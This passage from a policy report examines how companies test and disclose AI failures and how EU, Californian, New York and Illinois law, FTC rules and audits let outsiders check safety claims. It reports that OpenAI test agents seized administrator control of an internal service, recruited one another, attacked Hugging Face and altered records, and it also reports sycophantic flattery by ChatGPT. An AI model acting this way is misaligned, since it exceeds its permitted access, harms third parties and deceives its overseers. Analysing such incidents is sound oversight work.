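If the report is right, the tests found a serious fault and OpenAI acted on it before releasing the model to the public. Feffer and Sinha found no such case among their six red-team exercises. The case would also show that commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, although OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny by then and may have been more cautious than usual.

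The evidence is thin, though, because the public has only a news report about internal tests. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what the model was told not to do, how often it did it anyway, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. They would also need the same figures for earlier models, because the decision would look different if an older model still on sale exceeded its authority just as often. OpenAI could still publish the shelved model's results beside those of a later model on the same test, so that readers could see whether the company had fixed the fault.

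### What a handful of cases can't settle

These cases became known because they were conspicuous. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT was flattering them, and Hugging Face announced its own breach. The events of 27 June and 5 July had no outside victim. OpenAI disclosed them only after the later attack, and they might never have become public without it.

OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it has published so much about its failures. Ranking companies by known incidents would penalize those that disclose them. A company with no known incidents may have better safeguards, but it may also run fewer tests or disclose less.

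The cases don't provide a failure rate either. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face. That is 3.5% if the total was 20,000 and 1.4% if it was 50,000. But the agents recruited one another, so this was closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. A useful rate would also require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble.

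Companies can do better with more ordinary failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. This forecast is a rate that OpenAI can compare with the actual rate after release. But it covers only the kinds of failure OpenAI chose to count, so a similar forecast for the GPT-4o update would have missed the sycophancy unless OpenAI had chosen to count that too.

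The testers' warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 12 of every 40 updates, and two of those 12 turn out badly. Blocking all 12 would prevent two bad releases but also hold back ten good ones. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy, so outsiders can't tell whether releasing the April 2025 update despite their unease was careless or unlucky.

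It is harder to argue that the danger in July 2026 was clear only in hindsight. By 5 July, OpenAI staff had already confirmed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They could see that this was serious without knowing about Hugging Face, yet the tests resumed two days later. Staff had, however, blocked the flaw they knew about, and the agents later used a different one.

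Successful safeguards are harder to study than failed ones because they leave little evidence. If a filter stops a thousand people from getting instructions for a weapon, there is no victim and usually no report. Even the company can't tell how much harm the filter prevented, because some of those people would have given up anyway. A collection of incidents leaves out these successes, so it will make safeguards look worse than they are.

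METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Such a log would be more useful if it also recorded how many tests the company ran, how many alerts it received and which alerts staff dismissed. It would then have recorded the alert of 27 June, and the advice to let the test continue, two weeks before the breach.

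## What the law lets regulators and auditors check

METR can recommend that companies log their incidents, but it can't require it. A company that reports voluntarily decides what to record, what to show and how to describe it, and often faces no consequences if the description is wrong. A law can require the company to keep its test records, give someone outside the company a right to see them, and penalise false statements.

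These duties depend on each other. If the company behind the imagined chatbot has to keep its red-team records for five years but nobody may ask for them, the records will go unchecked. If the law punishes false statements but gives nobody access to the records, the company risks punishment mainly when an employee reveals that a statement was false. A regulator with a right of access may find no records if the company had no duty to write anything down.

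### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the broadest access. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

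An annex lists what the developer must keep on file, including the evaluation criteria, metrics and results and, where applicable, a detailed description of internal or external red teaming and of fine-tuning for safety. A company that says it red teamed such a model should therefore have a description of that work on file before anyone asks for it.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify the methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, provides much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

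Under the safety chapter, a company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it releases the model. The report includes the evaluation results and at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These are chosen at random so that a company can't easily show only its best ones, and the Office can ask for more.

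The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It then has to justify the omission in its report. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers unattractive terms may deter the qualified ones.

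The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines have the same ceiling as for unmarked AI content (3% of worldwide annual turnover for a large company), and the Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

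The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its information requests or the answers, so a company could spend months defending a safety claim to the Commission without its customers finding out.

### Three states with similar laws

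The United States has no equivalent federal statute. DLA Piper (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois are arguably becoming a national standard, since all three rely more on transparency and reporting than on limits to what companies may build.

The California Legislature passed the first of these laws, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers models that developers trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

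A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders can't tell a legitimate revision from a weaker promise, though a company can still weaken its framework if it explains the change.

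SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. California's attorney general enforces the ban, but no inspector routinely compares the published summaries with the records. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the law may be enforced only in "fairly egregious" cases. The group advocates stricter rules, but its concern is reasonable.

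Employees could supply some of the missing evidence. The law protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. A tester who knows that an exercise never took place could therefore report this, even if her contract forbids disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, which could eventually require more detail than the statute does. The office and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. Legal summaries differ on the penalties. BillTrack50 (2026) gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later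 ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

Illinois copied most of California's law and added an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this (Cooley, 2026).

The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In the report, the auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls, and explain the audit's method. The company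 then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

The state agency and the attorney general also receive only the redacted version, because the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions" even if they ask for it. In routine checks, the private auditor will therefore know more than the government. If the attorney general sued, the state could presumably seek the full report through the court, but it would need grounds to sue first.

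| Law or agreement | Who reports | To whom | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | AI Office, with outside evaluators under the Code | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Attorney general, in individual cases | January 2026 |
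| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | The public; Department of Financial Services | That department and the attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | The public; emergency management agency and attorney general | Independent auditor every year; attorney general | Registration January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 |
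| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | No legal duty to report | An outside auditor | September 2026 |

The laws differ even more in their penalties than in the access they give. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine under EU law would be $600 million. Illinois can fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation, about 26 minutes of its revenue, and $3 million for each later one. The company may well care more about the embarrassment of a published audit that lists deviations than about a fine of that size.

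### What counts as an incident

The three states also require companies to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, and Illinois allows 72 hours after a company has good reason to believe an incident occurred. New York's deadline is also 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

But the definition is narrow. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. In California, it would count only if a model had used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did alter some records during a test of hacking, not of deception, and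 a lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in counts.

The EU's Code has a broader list, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and gives signatories five days to report one.

### When a safety claim misleads customers

Older law covers some claims that the AI statutes miss. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim, and if it advertises that tests proved something, it needs to have those tests.

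In 2025 the FTC applied this to Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado had advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, an independent test found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC ordered the company to stop making such claims without evidence. A harm rate in a system card is the same sort of claim if it reaches customers and matters to them. Few people choose a chatbot by reading its system card, so a case would be easier if the company had repeated the figure in its advertising.

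Consumer law could give companies a reason to write less precisely, because a vague claim such as "our most secure model yet" is harder to challenge in court. Rules that require specific facts counter that incentive. SB 53 requires such facts about outside evaluators, but only in summary.

The FTC can order a company to hand over documents and answer questions during an investigation, and a court can enforce the order. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains a ban on repeating the claim rather than a fine. State consumer laws may add other remedies, and Illinois's AI law expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

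Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The confirmation does not show that any company made a false claim or broke the law.

### The White House accord

The day before, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Its terms resemble the Illinois audit, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. Trump called it "morally binding".

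A company that breaks the voluntary accord therefore faces criticism but no penalty under it. If the company tells customers that it complies, however, the FTC could treat that claim like any other deceptive statement.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI backs, would require companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

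### One claim, and who can ask for the evidence

Suppose the imagined company writes in its system card that "independent experts red-teamed the model before release", when in fact two contractors spent a weekend testing whether an earlier version would help with biological weapons. The sentence isn't quite false, but most readers would picture something more thorough.

In the EU, the AI Office can request the company's documentation if the model counts as having systemic risk. The Office would then learn who the two contractors were, which version they tested and for how long, or that the company had failed to document the test. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, its model report should already have explained why it considered them qualified. The Office could also have its own experts repeat the test.

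California requires the company to state the extent of outside involvement, and the company might argue that the phrase "independent experts" meets this requirement. The attorney general could challenge the sentence as misleading, but would first need a reason to investigate, perhaps a tip from one of the protected employees. New York's regulators will be in roughly the same position from January 2027, unless the new office writes stricter rules.

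From 2028, an auditor in Illinois can ask for the contractors' report as part of the annual audit, even if nobody suspects a problem. If the company promised in its framework to test the release version for two weeks, the weekend of testing is a deviation that belongs in the audit report. If it promised only to use third parties "where appropriate", it may have complied. The auditor could still question the sentence in the system card, because the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements.

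The FTC could demand the same papers if it opened an investigation and customers had relied on the claim. An auditor might see the papers under the White House accord, but the government couldn't use the accord to force the company to produce them.

If the contractors were instead psychiatrists looking for conversations that feed delusions, the frontier laws of all three states probably wouldn't apply. Illinois and California define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A chatbot that harms people one at a time doesn't meet this definition, however many it harms, though ordinary users are most likely to encounter this kind of harm. EU regulators could check the claim if the harm amounted to a systemic risk, but in the United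 States consumer law would be the more likely route.

None of these laws lets a journalist or a customer demand the test records. A person who sues over an injury may get them through the court, but Illinois's act creates no private right to sue.

### California's market for auditors

The final version of California's SB 53 does not require audits, though an early version did. Those audits would have been annual and started only in 2030, to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

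Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 try to build that industry first. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would have to show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Hiring one brings a modest benefit, because if somebody later sues the company over harm from its model, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

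The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must follow rules on independence, and the public can report misconduct.

Illinois's audits begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors in Illinois will have to work without either. Their experience could help California write better rules.

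### Whether compulsory audits are worth it

Cost is the easiest objection to assess. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the responsible agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost the state $5–10 million a year. An annual audit will add fees and staff time for the developer, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need one. Even a $5 million audit would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest. Companies would have a stronger objection to duplicate audits. Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if one is created, and SB 813 calls for California's agency to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable.

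The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, which few organisations have. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an assessor that earns most of its income from other work for the same developer would qualify. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. The delay until 2028 also helps, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit before then.

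Opponents also argue that auditors have no agreed standards to audit against. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would breed distrust. A supporter replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could provide similar confidence. That is a fair aim, but accountants have detailed rules for what a set of accounts should contain. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still underdeveloped for frontier AI. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish such standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has no commission.

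Even without a common standard, the auditor can check whether the company ran the reported test on the version it named and whether it followed its own framework, because these are questions of fact. A standard matters more for judging whether the test was good enough. An Illinois auditor could truthfully find that a company fully complied with a framework that requires very little.

An audit could become a box-ticking exercise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find. In Illinois, a company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations unless it has also broken the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*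 (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing hiring software as a warning, because the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees the auditors of AI companies and can revoke their accreditation. Their model is the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could have a different team repeat one audit in ten. If the second team regularly found deviations the first had missed, the state would know that its audits were too lenient.
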